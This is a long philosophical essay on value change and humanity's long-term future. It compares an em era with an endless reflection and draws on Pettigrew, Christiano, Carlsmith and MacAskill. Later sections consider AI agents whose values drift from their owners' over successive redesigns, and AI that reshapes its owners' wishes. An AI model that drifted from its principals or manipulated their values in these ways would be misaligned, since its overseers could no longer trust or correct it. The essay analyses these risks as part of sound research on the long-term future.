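People who judge by present values at least know roughly what those values are, but an Athenian in 400 BC could have used the same standard to defend slavery forever. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested tying the future to humanity's values as of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if almost everyone later came to want things that people today actively hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. But the commenter acknowledged that earlier civilisations would have used this rule to lock in the worship of God and the obedience of wives.

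Present values may still deserve some protection, even though they come from causes that could easily have been different. People sometimes argue that this is a reason not to protect them, but it is true of every value, including honesty and the hatred of cruelty, so it can't be used to decide which values to give up. Someone who learns that they would have cared about other things if they had grown up elsewhere has a reason to re-examine their values, but they can do so only by relying on other values they still trust.

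People today also disagree about how human the future should be. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view with the view that a great future must differ radically from humanity today, in its values and perhaps in who lives there. People who hold the second view would consider an endless reflection a failure by their present values. A poll could show which view is more common, but it wouldn't give the minority a reason to change their minds.

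### Would the residents' approval settle it?

Hanson advises looking at the em era as its typical residents would. This is a good way to understand people very different from us, and it corrects the habit of imagining oneself, unchanged, in an em's job. But it doesn't work well as a standard of value, because people selected or altered to like their lives will approve of almost any life.

Suppose one person in a hundred would enjoy working twelve hours a day and would calmly accept being deleted. If employers scan 100,000 people and copy only the thousand who fit, every em will approve of the em era, even though 99% of the people scanned would have hated it.

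Adaptive preferences are wants that change to fit a person's circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster explained them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected to how the fox formed this opinion. The fox had learned nothing about the grapes, and frustration had changed his mind without his noticing. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who live with lasting poverty or subordination often lower their hopes to what seems possible, so their contentment can hide how badly off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that we should judge lives by what people are able to do, such as stay healthy, learn, play and take part in politics, as well as by how satisfied they are.

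Static worlds have the same problem. Hanson expects people in a static world to get used to it until they see it as ideal, and children raised there would never meet anyone who had tried another way of life. Suppose 99% of people would approve of this world if it were good, and 98% would approve if it were bad. Learning that one resident approves should then raise someone's confidence that the world is good from 50% to only about 50.3%.

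Selection and upbringing distort approval differently, though. Employers who pick a woman because she already loves her work haven't changed her mind. Her enjoyment is real and is good evidence that the life suits her, but it is poor evidence that the life would suit most people, and we can't learn anything from it about the people nobody copied. The first ems would also remember life as humans, so they could compare the two, which nobody born into a static world could do. This advantage would disappear once engineers began to adjust what ems enjoy.

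According to Lantz, Hanson suggested to Mowshowitz that people who dislike strange futures when they hear them described might come to approve of most of them if they had time to adapt. Hanson may well be right, but if people would eventually approve of nearly everything, their approval can't help us choose between an em era and an endless reflection.

The danger is greatest when the residents have no complaints. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that groups who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by persuading, protesting and striking. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Designers might one day create digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy a kind of servitude that is nevertheless wrong. And if the residents of a static world chose not to create trillions of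 people, none of those people could object.

Nussbaum's approach doesn't rely on the residents' satisfaction. Someone using a list of capabilities like hers would count the lack of leisure against the em era and the forbidden ways of life against the static world. But somebody has to write the list, and if people today write it, they are again judging both futures by present values.

### When a choice changes the person who makes it

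Individuals face a small version of this problem when they decide whether to have a child or move abroad, since either choice may change what they care about. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which values a person should use in such cases. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and taking a conservation job. She values independence enough that police work would frustrate her now. But people's values tend to adjust to their work, and after some years in the police she would value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values slightly better than the conservation job would suit her current ones.

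Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The self who exists now makes the decision, but makes it for the whole group. If we leave out uncertainty, the value of an option is

(weight of self 1 × value that self 1 gives the option) + (weight of self 2 × value that self 2 gives it) + ...

where the weights add up to 1 and each self has the values that it would have if the person took that option.

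On this account, "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who, like the ill woman in the discussion of person-affecting views, can have a healthy child if she waits a few months. She will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice, so her later gladness favours neither option. Her present preference for a healthy child decides between them.

His example of the taste pills shows that we should compare how much you would like each outcome once you had it. One menu offers a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The other offers a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, followed by chocolate. After either meal, you would prefer chocolate to lemon sorbet. But you should obviously take the first menu, because you would love what you got.

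Invented ratings can apply this to the two futures:

| Who is judging | Em era | Endless reflection |
|---|---|---|
| People now | 30 | 60 |
| Ems | 80 | 20 |
| People in the static world | 0 | 70 |

Ems prefer their own era by 60 points, and people in the static world prefer theirs by 70. Neither gap matters on Pettigrew's account, because nobody will get the future that they reject. The relevant figures are the 80 that ems give their era and the 70 that static people give their world, together with the ratings of people now. If the residents of either future have a weight of *w* and people now have the rest, the em era is better only if

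(1 − *w*) × 30 + *w* × 80 > (1 − *w*) × 60 + *w* × 70

which means that *w* must be above 75%.

The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how anyone sets them. But he recommends giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories or values. If ems differ more from us than people in a static world would, they get less weight. With a weight of 20% for ems and 50% for people in the static world, the em era scores 40 and the endless reflection 65.

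This rule also limits the damage that adaptive preferences can do. Suppose an engineer made ems who rated their era at a million. With fixed weights, those ems would outvote everybody. Pettigrew considers a similar case, in which a man wants to make a donation that his future self opposes more and more strongly. As the future self's values move further from the man's present ones, their weight falls, so extreme feelings don't automatically win. But over hundreds of generations, the weight of people with very different values could fall almost to zero, and the calculation would then give nearly the same answer as present values alone.

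The method is even harder to apply to whole societies. In a later summary, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew notes that the same kind of problem arises for societies that try to shape the far future of humanity. He thinks a person has something like a moral duty to give future selves some weight, because the decision affects them. But a person who becomes a parent is still the same person in some sense, whereas ems and static people would be different populations, and only one of them would ever exist. The method also requires putting the ratings of humans and ems on one scale, and Pettigrew devotes a whole chapter to comparing the ratings of just one person's selves.

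Pettigrew thinks the dead may deserve weight too. In one of his examples, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her. Roshni may reasonably let her late grandmother's wishes tip her towards going to university. In the same way, people now might owe something to ancestors who worked for a future they hoped would honour their families and gods. He limits his claim about benefiting the dead to things it was permissible for them to value, which presumably excludes owning slaves. Somebody then has to decide which past values were permissible, and people in the past would not all have agreed.

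Another difficulty is that people's values sometimes change against their will. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that such changes may come from within a person, from outside forces or from no particular cause, and that philosophers have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. Most people would trust a woman's new love of her work more if she had grown into it than if her employer had adjusted her mind to produce it. Ems in an unconstrained era might have little say in such adjustments, and children in a static world would have no say in how they were schooled.

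### Did values improve, or only come to resemble ours?

If past changes in values were mostly progress, people could be more relaxed about future ones. But past changes would look like progress even if values had wandered at random. In a random walk of a hundred steps, the typical distance from the start to the end is ten steps. After 75 steps, the typical distance left to the end is five, and after 99 it is one. So people who judge past values by how close they are to their own will see steady progress, whichever values they ended up with. Forethought's essay calls it trivial that values have trended towards modern values.

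Carlsmith's test is better because it asks whether people in the past would have endorsed the changes on reflection. Mowshowitz thinks they mostly would. In Lantz's account, he told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would be shocked at first but then approve of longer lives, less disease and better houses. He expected a more mixed reaction to modern attitudes, but thought most people would accept most of them on reflection, including the end of slavery. Hanson wanted to separate growth in power from change in values. The distinction matters because a Greek could admire modern medicine without endorsing modern marriage.

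Slavery provides the best evidence for progress, because the case against it doesn't depend on modern values. Enslaved people in every age had reason to want their freedom, and many fought for it or ran away. A Greek master could have seen this without modern ideas if he had given their interests the same weight as his own. Hanson leaves slavery off his list of changes that ancient people would dislike. He could reply that abolition spread for reasons other than its merits, and many countries did abolish slavery under pressure from Britain, according to Forethought's essay. But people can adopt a true belief under pressure, so abolition could still be an improvement even if it spread that way.

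Religion is harder to judge, because much of the disagreement is about facts. Mowshowitz's worshipper of Apollo could give up a failed bargain without changing what he cared about. But someone who loved the god for his own sake, or thought a life without worship was a poor one, would lose something that no new fact could replace. So the decline of ancient religion partly corrected a factual mistake and partly changed values in a way that believers might never have endorsed.

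Family duty supports Hanson better than either of these. Mowshowitz thought that respect for elders and devotion to family had mostly been necessary for prosperity and social order, so people could drop them once they were no longer needed. Hanson answered that most people never saw their attitudes to marriage, children or nation as means to something else. A man who looks after his father because he believes a good son should won't stop caring about that duty when he hears that the state pays pensions. He might welcome his daughter's freedom to choose a husband and still be horrified to find old people living alone. It is hard to see what argument would show that either he or we are wrong.

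Some changes look like decline, depending on who is judging. Forethought's essay gives examples from a total utilitarian's perspective. If the American birth rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of whom would presumably have enjoyed their lives. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year. People rarely mention such changes when they celebrate moral progress, partly because it can be awkward to say that earlier people were right about something.

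Values have also converged. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, finds that people in richer societies put more weight on self-expression and less on tradition. Most undemocratic governments now at least pretend to be democratic. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations that don't involve moral insight. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave through historical luck, and a German victory in the Second World War could have spread different ones. Liberal societies may have done better economically in an age that needed educated workers. Or trade and the fear of war may have given countries reason to conform. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further progress once machines do the work. The economic advantage could even reverse in an em era, because employers would have use for obedience and self-denial.

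Values that change through both progress and drift can still improve overall, as long as progress is faster than drift. But the history of slavery, religion and family duty is too mixed for us to measure how fast either one happens.

Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine, though not very happy, with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson asked whether most random futures would also be good if most random pasts were. Mowshowitz replied that he could accept past values because of the particular features of biological humans. If he is right, the early em era should pass his test fairly easily, because ems have human minds, but whatever replaced them might fail it.

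### Does reflection lead people to the same place?

Idealised values would provide one standard for everybody only if people who reflected for long enough came to agree. If a hundred people reflected well and reached a hundred different answers, each would have their own idealised values, but there would be no single set for humanity as a whole.

People use the word "reflection" to mean different things, which makes agreement harder to predict. It can mean learning facts, such as whether fish feel pain, or comparing two outcomes in detail and choosing one. Both are useful to almost anyone with goals. But it can also mean asking whether happiness really matters, or whether to care about animals at all, and there is no standard way to do this or to tell when it has gone well. Two people who both want humanity to reflect for ten thousand years may therefore have quite different activities in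 mind.

Forethought's essay argues that people are further from agreement than their almost universal desire for health, wealth and freedom suggests. These things help people pursue nearly any goal, so even people whose goals conflict want them. The conflict would appear once people had enough power to pursue those goals to the limit, like the extremely powerful agents that Carlsmith described.

Pressure to conform also hides disagreement. The Mormon Church practised and defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now could move far apart with more of it, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but could be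 very far apart after a hundred miles.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the open questions in a moral view its "free parameters". Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters must still decide which experiences are best, what physical systems produce them and how to trade off one kind against another. If two careful thinkers have an 80% chance of agreeing on each question, and the questions are independent, they have about an 11% chance of agreeing on all of ten questions and about a 1% chance of agreeing on all of twenty. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much to trust one's first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive and how far to let the process change one's mind.

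Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* worry about even smaller choices. One asks whether a person trying to solve ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, since each book changes how they will read the next. The same commenter compares moral conviction to the certainty of a teenager who wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and then hates the job. Someone equally certain about happiness could fill the universe with it and leave nobody able to notice the mistake. Another commenter doubts that people have "true values" for very unfamiliar situations. On this view, people invent an answer when they get there, and could have invented a different one.

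Better thinkers might overcome some of this, because much moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes or errors of reasoning that a very capable AI could point out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. But they doubt that people would obey the results. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who already share their outlook. Similarly, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers, and buy the present anyway. Explaining the results may not help much either if the argument takes a million years to appreciate. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

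Wealth might make people more generous, because a person with a billion times today's income soon runs out of ordinary things to buy, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. People could also still want galaxies for selfish reasons, such as simply to own them.

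Wei Dai worries instead about how well people reflect. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July 2026, he complains that "long reflection" makes lack of time sound like humanity's main problem. He thinks people don't realise how bad they are at philosophy, are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments, and care a great deal about status while rarely admitting it in discussions of the future. Given more time, such people could simply make more confident mistakes. He is hopeful because humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long period, and he would like to protect the conditions that allowed it.

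Toby Ord replied in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he would support both projects and sees them as parts of the same thing. He is optimistic because people made progress over the last three thousand years, often when very few had the freedom to think. He believes that if humanity removes the traps and gives the process long enough, "we should get there". He doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, because it might make it easier to get stuck. He also objects that Hanson attacks a "straw man", because neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends. They would hold back only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy.

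That reply makes Ord's own proposal much less static, but it doesn't show that reflection converges. His evidence is the same moral history that might be partly the result of luck. Dai also doubts the order of the plan, because he thinks humanity can't be secure until it has mostly corrected itself. Before then, people might make an irreversible mistake or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence.

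### Finding the answer or making one

How much disagreement matters depends on what reflection is for. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they see reflection as an inquiry into what those truths are. On their view, if a thousand people disagree, at most one of their answers is completely right. Moral anti-realists deny that there are such truths. They see reflection as a way to work out, or perhaps decide, what one cares about, so two people can both do it perfectly and still disagree.

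One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that even the best available process can miss the truth. Someone might spend a hundred years factorising a very long number by the best method they could find and get only some of the factors, and a hypnotist might then persuade them of a false answer. Another commenter replied that a number has its factors before anyone looks for them, whereas on an anti-realist view of ethics there may be no answer except the one the process produces. Both points seem right, so a realist has to believe that ethical questions have answers before anyone looks for them, and that even the best process can miss those answers.

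Moral realism gives people a reason to reflect, but they can't assume they will like the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that if there is a correct moral view, most people would find it weird or even alien. People might learn it and not want to act on it. Or, if believing a moral claim always motivates people somewhat, they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

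Realism doesn't settle which future is better either. If more happy lives are always better, an endless reflection would be a catastrophe, especially if its philosophers discovered this and never acted on it. If it is wrong to create minds to work them and then delete them, the em era would be full of wrongs that ems don't notice. And if humanity ought to leave the rest of the universe alone, a static society on Earth might be close to ideal. A realist who is unsure which of these is true has a reason to want a reflection that ends, which is a different future from an endless one.

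Some realists might hope that competition alone would lead to the truth, and Forethought's essay describes one way this could happen. People who care about others far in the future save more of their wealth, so over a long time they could come to own most of it. They might also have more children. Selected change would then favour patience and perhaps altruism, even in an unconstrained em era. But a patient fanatic saves just as much as a patient philanthropist, so competition would reward good planning whatever its goal. The most important decisions might also come before the savings had time to grow.

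Anti-realists have a problem with the long reflection that realists don't. Suppose an anti-realist today wants the future to follow her own idealised values. A 10,000-year reflection would end with the idealised values of people five hundred generations later, who had grown up in a society unlike hers. A realist needn't mind this, since later inquirers can discover the same truth as earlier ones, just as modern chemists can check a result from 1800. The anti-realist would have to hope that later generations' values stayed close to hers, or find a faster way to reflect, such as the personal simulations that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

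Such simulations might reduce her need for a pause, but they would not give her a standard that binds anyone else. On the simplest anti-realist view, a future is better if the person judging it prefers it. Hanson can prefer ems, Alexander can prefer human leisure, and neither has made a mistake. More sophisticated versions appeal to what each would prefer after reflection, but the two might still disagree. An anti-realist can therefore rank the two futures with complete confidence without being able to show that an opponent who has reflected equally well is mistaken.

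People who never agree on values could still make a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a large group that wants a common-sense utopia and a small one that wants the greatest total welfare. If the large group took the Milky Way and the small group took all the other reachable galaxies, each would get nearly everything it wanted. They think this might work even if only one person in a million had the right values and wanted to act on them, provided that threats didn't undermine the deal. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, partly because of such arguments.

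A deal of this kind would require people to have something to trade. In an unconstrained em era, groups that lost the competition might own nothing by the time anyone divided the galaxies. If the reflection never ended, everyone could still bargain over the galaxies, but nobody would ever be allowed to take their share.

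## Can values be protected without stopping change?

Several arrangements lie between an unconstrained em era and an endless reflection. Each keeps a few things fixed and lets the rest change.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | What may change | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for an em economy | limits on copying, minimum living conditions, limits on altering minds | technology, wealth, culture | governments that inspect computers | work moves to places with looser rules |
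| AI agents compete while people think | each group's claim to what its agents earn | people's values, at their own pace | the agents, backed by treaties | people manipulate one another, or the agents' values shift |
| A ban on minds that want only to expand | the absence of such minds | almost everything else | a power that can inspect anyone who makes minds | one group escapes, or the power becomes a tyranny |
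| Many communities with a right to leave | the right to leave and a ban on conquest | each community's way of life | an authority above the communities | the fastest-growing community crowds out the rest |
| A way station that keeps options open | an open way of making decisions, plus a few temporary bans | what people decide | a group of states | the process hardens, or values change before anyone decides |

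### Rules for an em economy

The forum ranking put a constrained em era first but left the constraints unspecified. One possibility is a limit on copying. If the law allowed at most a million copies of any person, a trillion ems would have to come from at least a million originals instead of a thousand. A limit on the total number of ems would keep wages above the cost of hardware, because employers would have to compete for workers. A welfare floor could guarantee every em some leisure, the right to quit, and slow retirement instead of deletion. Lawmakers could also forbid employers from adjusting the parts of an em's mind that control what she enjoys.

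Most such rules make labour more expensive. If an em must have a fifth of her time free, each hour of her work costs 25% more. Her wage was already close to the cost of running her, so her employer can't offset the increase by paying her less. But ems are files, so he can move her to another country as fast as a network can transmit her. Any government that wants the business therefore has a reason to offer looser rules.

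Fast growth then magnifies a small difference. Suppose a strict region has 95% of the world economy and doubles its output every five weeks, while a lax region has 5% and doubles every four. After two years, the strict region has only about a third of the total. To protect more than a shrinking minority of ems, its government would have to bring the lax region under the same rules early. That would mean inspecting almost every large computer on Earth. This is much less than supervising all of ordinary life, but probably more than any arms treaty has attempted.

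Some rules would survive without this effort. Hanson expects free workers to produce more than slaves, so a right to quit might cost employers nothing. Rules that protect things no employer gains from, such as play, are most at risk.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill described another way that protection could fail. He calls something a "moral public good" if many people care about it a little, for moral reasons, but nobody would pay for it alone. If a million people each give up a dollar, each sees a million dollars go to something they value. They would all vote for such a tax, but each would do even better by escaping it. The welfare of other people's ems might well be a good of this kind.

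MacAskill adds that people who could edit their own minds might first remove their concern for the common good, leaving them no reason to contribute to it. If everybody did this, the value would disappear without anyone deciding against it. He sees this as a reason to have a "leviathan", a power that can make everyone contribute.

Hanson doubts more than whether constraints chosen after a long reflection could be enforced. He gave no reasons in the forum thread, but his other arguments suggest two. First, people who had debated for centuries without running any ems would be regulating a society they had never seen, much as people in 1960 would have been guessing about computers. Second, a single set of rules for the whole world would leave fewer independent cultures to show which rules were mistakes.

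Values are harder to protect in the ages after the em era than during it. A law against adjusting an em's reward centre has no effect once engineers build workers that don't have one. Someone would have to keep extending the law to new kinds of mind, and an authority that could do this through every later age would be as hard to dislodge as the world government that Hanson fears. A constrained em era avoids the static world fairly easily, because invention and growth continue. But it protects what people value only as long as a nearly global authority stays strong and well run.

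### Thinking while AI agents compete

Competition would reshape ems so thoroughly because they would do the competing themselves. In *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their owners intend, proposed separating competition from deliberation, by which he means thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes people in whatever ways help them win and makes them adopt whichever ideas spread best.

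Christiano thinks a pause in competition is too ambitious to rely on, since it would have to stop any economic development that might later give somebody an advantage. Under his alternative, AI agents earn money for rivals and keep them safe while the rivals think at whatever pace suits them. When the rivals know what they want, they tell the agents how to use what the agents have gained. He pictures many people continuing to live recognisably human lives and changing themselves slowly, while technology advances quickly elsewhere.

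This removes the feature that could make a reflection endless. Nobody needs a worldwide vote to end it, because each group stops when it is ready and the economy isn't paused in the meantime. People also wouldn't get used to a static world, because the world would keep changing.

Persuasion is harder to deal with. People need to talk to one another to think well, but they can also use talk to manipulate each other. Each side therefore has a motive to get smarter faster than the other, and may hand its thinking to an AI it doesn't fully trust. Rivals could think separately, perhaps for a very long time, but either might have turned hostile by the time they met again. Christiano expects this to be messy and has no clean answer.

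Bargaining has a similar problem. Before two rivals know who will end up richer, both would promise to treat the loser with respect. But if their agents compete much faster than the rivals can talk, the contest is decided before they can make a deal, and the winner no longer has a selfish reason to promise anything. Christiano suggests they might agree not to look at the result until they have reached a deal.

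He also worries about what people might do if they no longer had to compete. Someone who never thinks seriously about how to use her resources would normally lose out to people who care more about having influence later. A community whose bad habits of thought lead it to insane conclusions would normally lose out to people with more accurate views. Without competition, both would keep their resources.

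In the comments on *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai took this worry much further. He pointed out that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies feared conquest or wanted to live as well as Europeans did. Without such pressure, he thought, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal things about themselves. He guessed that bad deliberation would lose humanity more than half the value it could have achieved. As evidence that standards were already slipping, he cited personal attacks in local policy debates and his failure to talk people close to him out of believing that an American election had been stolen.

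Christiano guessed that the future would lose about 10% of its value to mistakes that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. On those figures, competition saves only about 5% of the future's value, so it isn't worth having if it destroys more than that. Dai's examples show that bad standards can spread quickly, but not that a society would never recover from them. Christiano replied that violence and insecure property played a part in many of history's worst cases of backsliding, and his plan would remove both. But there is little evidence for either guess, because no society has ever reflected in such safety.

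The plan also needs more global agreement than it first appears to. A commenter pointed out that groups spreading through space at full speed might never be able to talk to one another again. Christiano replied that he expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, and that a year's delay would lose only about a billionth of the future's value. He had imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but admitted that they might not get that long. His best guess was that quick early agreements would protect slow thinkers from losing most of what they had, though this would depend on faster thinkers keeping those agreements.

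### Can people keep their values while they compete?

Christiano's plan depends on agents that stay loyal as they become more capable. An agent that competes for a long time has to redesign itself repeatedly, or build successors, and each new version might want something slightly different. Checking each version for such changes takes resources. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one uses 5% of what it has to check each new version while the other doesn't check at all. After fifty versions, the group that checks has about 8% as much as its rival.

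A patient agent could copy whatever works now and follow its own values later, but only if it can preserve those values through every redesign with little effort. Someone who is happy with any successor that prospers doesn't need to make this effort. Carelessness about values probably helps most on a new frontier, where nobody has claimed the resources and the newest designs are the hardest to check. A settled world with slow growth allows more time to be careful.

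The careless group may not win in any sense it cares about, since its rich successors may share few of its values. Agents that pass on their values also have more descendants who resemble them. Competition should therefore favour some loyalty to old values, though probably less than their holders would like.

Perfectly loyal agents wouldn't solve the problem if their owners' values changed. AI that can satisfy people's wishes could probably also change those wishes, through persuasion, drugs or genetic engineering. The people alive at each step might approve of the next one, and the AI would then serve the new wishes. After enough steps, people might want nothing that anyone now alive would recognise as good.

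If values and success stay linked, nobody can fix the values of the distant future, but people can affect where the changes start. Animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since. Continued change also makes it harder to devote the universe to one fanatical goal forever. It may be wiser to create successors whose success we would welcome for its own sake than to rely on giving orders to strange ones. Early ems would be good candidates because they start with human minds. This is a reason to prefer them to less human machines, though it doesn't justify leaving them unregulated.

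### Can goodness compete?

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith discussed what would happen after engineers had learned to make AI do what its owners want. He thinks humans will almost certainly become useless as workers eventually, but denies that human values must therefore lose out. For example, a parent can hire a guard to protect her children. A machine could replace the guard while the parent's love still directs the work and her children are still what she values.

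Ems don't allow this separation. An em does the work partly for her own purposes, and much of what is at stake is her own life. An employer who adjusts her to work better may also change what she wants and how good her life is. In this respect, a future in which unfeeling machines work for people is safer for human values than an em era, even if the machines are much less like us.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can do damage. In an arms race, every side ends up worse off than if all had spent less on weapons, so all have a reason to sign a treaty. But one group may lose simply because its rivals value something that helps them win, and those rivals have no reason to sign a treaty.

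Christiano had earlier suggested that good values need not be a competitive disadvantage, an idea known as the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, a utilitarian competing for the stars with an agent that wants only paperclips could copy everything her rival does until the end, when she would make happy minds instead of paperclips. If the assumption holds, people with good values can expand first and pursue those values later.

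Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent he calls a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian can't do the same, because she would destroy the resources she wanted to use. She can't bargain with the locust to stop either, because it wants to burn them.

How much a group loses by travelling more slowly than another depends on whether they want the same stars. If they set out in different directions and never meet, a group that travels 1% more slowly reaches about 3% less space in a given time, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If they leave the same planet for the same stars, and the first to arrive keeps each one, the slower group gets almost nothing.

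A fair division in advance would prevent most of this loss if each side could defend its share. One reader of the talk estimated about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and thought that ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the value at stake. The reader considered the race to launch first a separate danger because it penalises anyone who stops to reflect.

Even without locusts, expanding first may defeat its own purpose. Good people may expand more slowly because they refuse to lie or steal, or because they have fragile humans to protect. If the most efficient way to expand used billions of miserable ems, a utilitarian might accept the misery for a larger reward later, but someone who thinks it wrong to create such lives couldn't. Carlsmith argues that the success of liberal democracies is limited comfort, because a hundred years or so is a small sample of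 the ways a society could organise itself.

He is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep getting smarter, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. Constant competition might also produce many kinds of creatures. He thinks pleasure is less likely to survive, and he doubts that cooperation among the strong would extend to kindness towards the weak. So Bostrom's fear that competition would remove welfare seems reasonable but unproven.

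Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts, although the constraint might itself bring tyranny or stagnation. A ban on creating locusts would have to be either vague or easy to evade, even though it sounds much narrower than a halt to change, because values can move gradually towards growth for its own sake. A company that expands to serve its customers may come to expand out of habit, with no clear point at which it became a locust. The ban would also have to apply everywhere, since a single group that escaped it might outgrow everyone who obeyed.

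Changing the conditions that determine which values win might work better. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so no agent is the most competitive in every environment. If law protected whoever held a star system, for example, an agent would gain nothing by burning one galaxy to raid another. Such rules would let values keep changing while making ruthlessness less of an advantage, though enforcing them across a galaxy would still take a common power or very strong defences.

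A civilisation that restrained itself might also lose to aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith suspects none are close enough to matter, because life may be extremely rare. Hanson expects an expanding civilisation to meet others eventually. If he is right, a ban on locusts protects good values only until then.

### Many communities with a right to leave

People could let different communities live by different values instead of choosing which values to protect. MacAskill's Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* mentions several versions of this idea in a footnote. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" of many communities that people could leave freely and that could not impose their vision on others. Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar, as is MacAskill's own "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices are supposed to make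 the best societies win over time.

This arrangement is probably the best protection against everyone getting stuck at once. One community could stay as it is for ten thousand years while its neighbour became a city of ems, and each would mainly risk its own members. It also provides the independent cultures that Hanson wants. An authority above the communities would have to prevent conquest and keep people free to leave. These duties are few, but the authority would need more force than any community and the ability to act in all of them.

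The right to leave protects only people who want to leave. A community could keep its members without blocking their exit if it altered their minds or raised children to know nothing else. To make the right meaningful, the authority would need rules about schooling and changes to minds. But it would then be deciding which values people could pass on, and this arrangement was supposed to avoid that.

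Copying causes a different problem for MacAskill's version, which relies on people moving to better societies, because a community of ems can grow without attracting anybody. If it copies a million willing members overnight, it adds more people than a pleasant town could attract in decades. If land or votes depended on population, such communities would soon dominate.

Fixed shares of land and votes would prevent this, but they would also remove much of the selection that Hanson thinks keeps cultures healthy. A community with ruinous habits could keep its share for as long as the authority guaranteed it. As a middle course, Christiano has suggested that states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. That might work for ems too if a community gained land only when people chose to move there, and not when it copied its existing members.

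### Viatopia

*Viatopia* (Forethought, 7 January 2026), the essay with the footnote about plural communities, is mainly about states of society from which people are likely to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill calls such a state a viatopia and compares it to high ground from which lost travellers can see where to go next. The long reflection is one proposal for a viatopia, but he no longer wants to assume that it must take long, because AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

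Forethought's newsletter version defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This standard is demanding, because MacAskill elsewhere puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, and a viatopia would have to raise that value roughly five- to tenfold.

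The definition sets a standard for a society's prospects without specifying its institutions. MacAskill offers a provisional list of things that would be useful whatever people later decided, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants people to keep many options open, to be able and motivated to reflect, and to debate in ways that help better arguments prevail. He promised later essays on what a viatopia would be like in practice, but Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, which lists his articles up to April 2026, shows no second essay under the name "viatopia".

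His list also includes making the structures of a viatopia stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This revives the original worry, because mistakes in such structures may persist. He acknowledged the tension in the interview with 80,000 Hours, the most recent of these statements. He uses the term "lock-out" for deliberately fixing in place a process that stays open-ended. His model is the American constitution, which at its best protects free speech and lets people experiment and adapt.

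His example of a lock-out is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. He thinks humanity isn't yet ready to decide who should own space, or whether anyone should, and later ships might never catch up with the first ones. The ban would be far easier to enforce than a long reflection, because inspectors would watch launches and leave medicine, business and family life alone. Very little would be lost even if Christiano's estimate of the loss from delay were a thousand times too low. And because the ban has an end date, a small group couldn't prolong it by refusing to agree.

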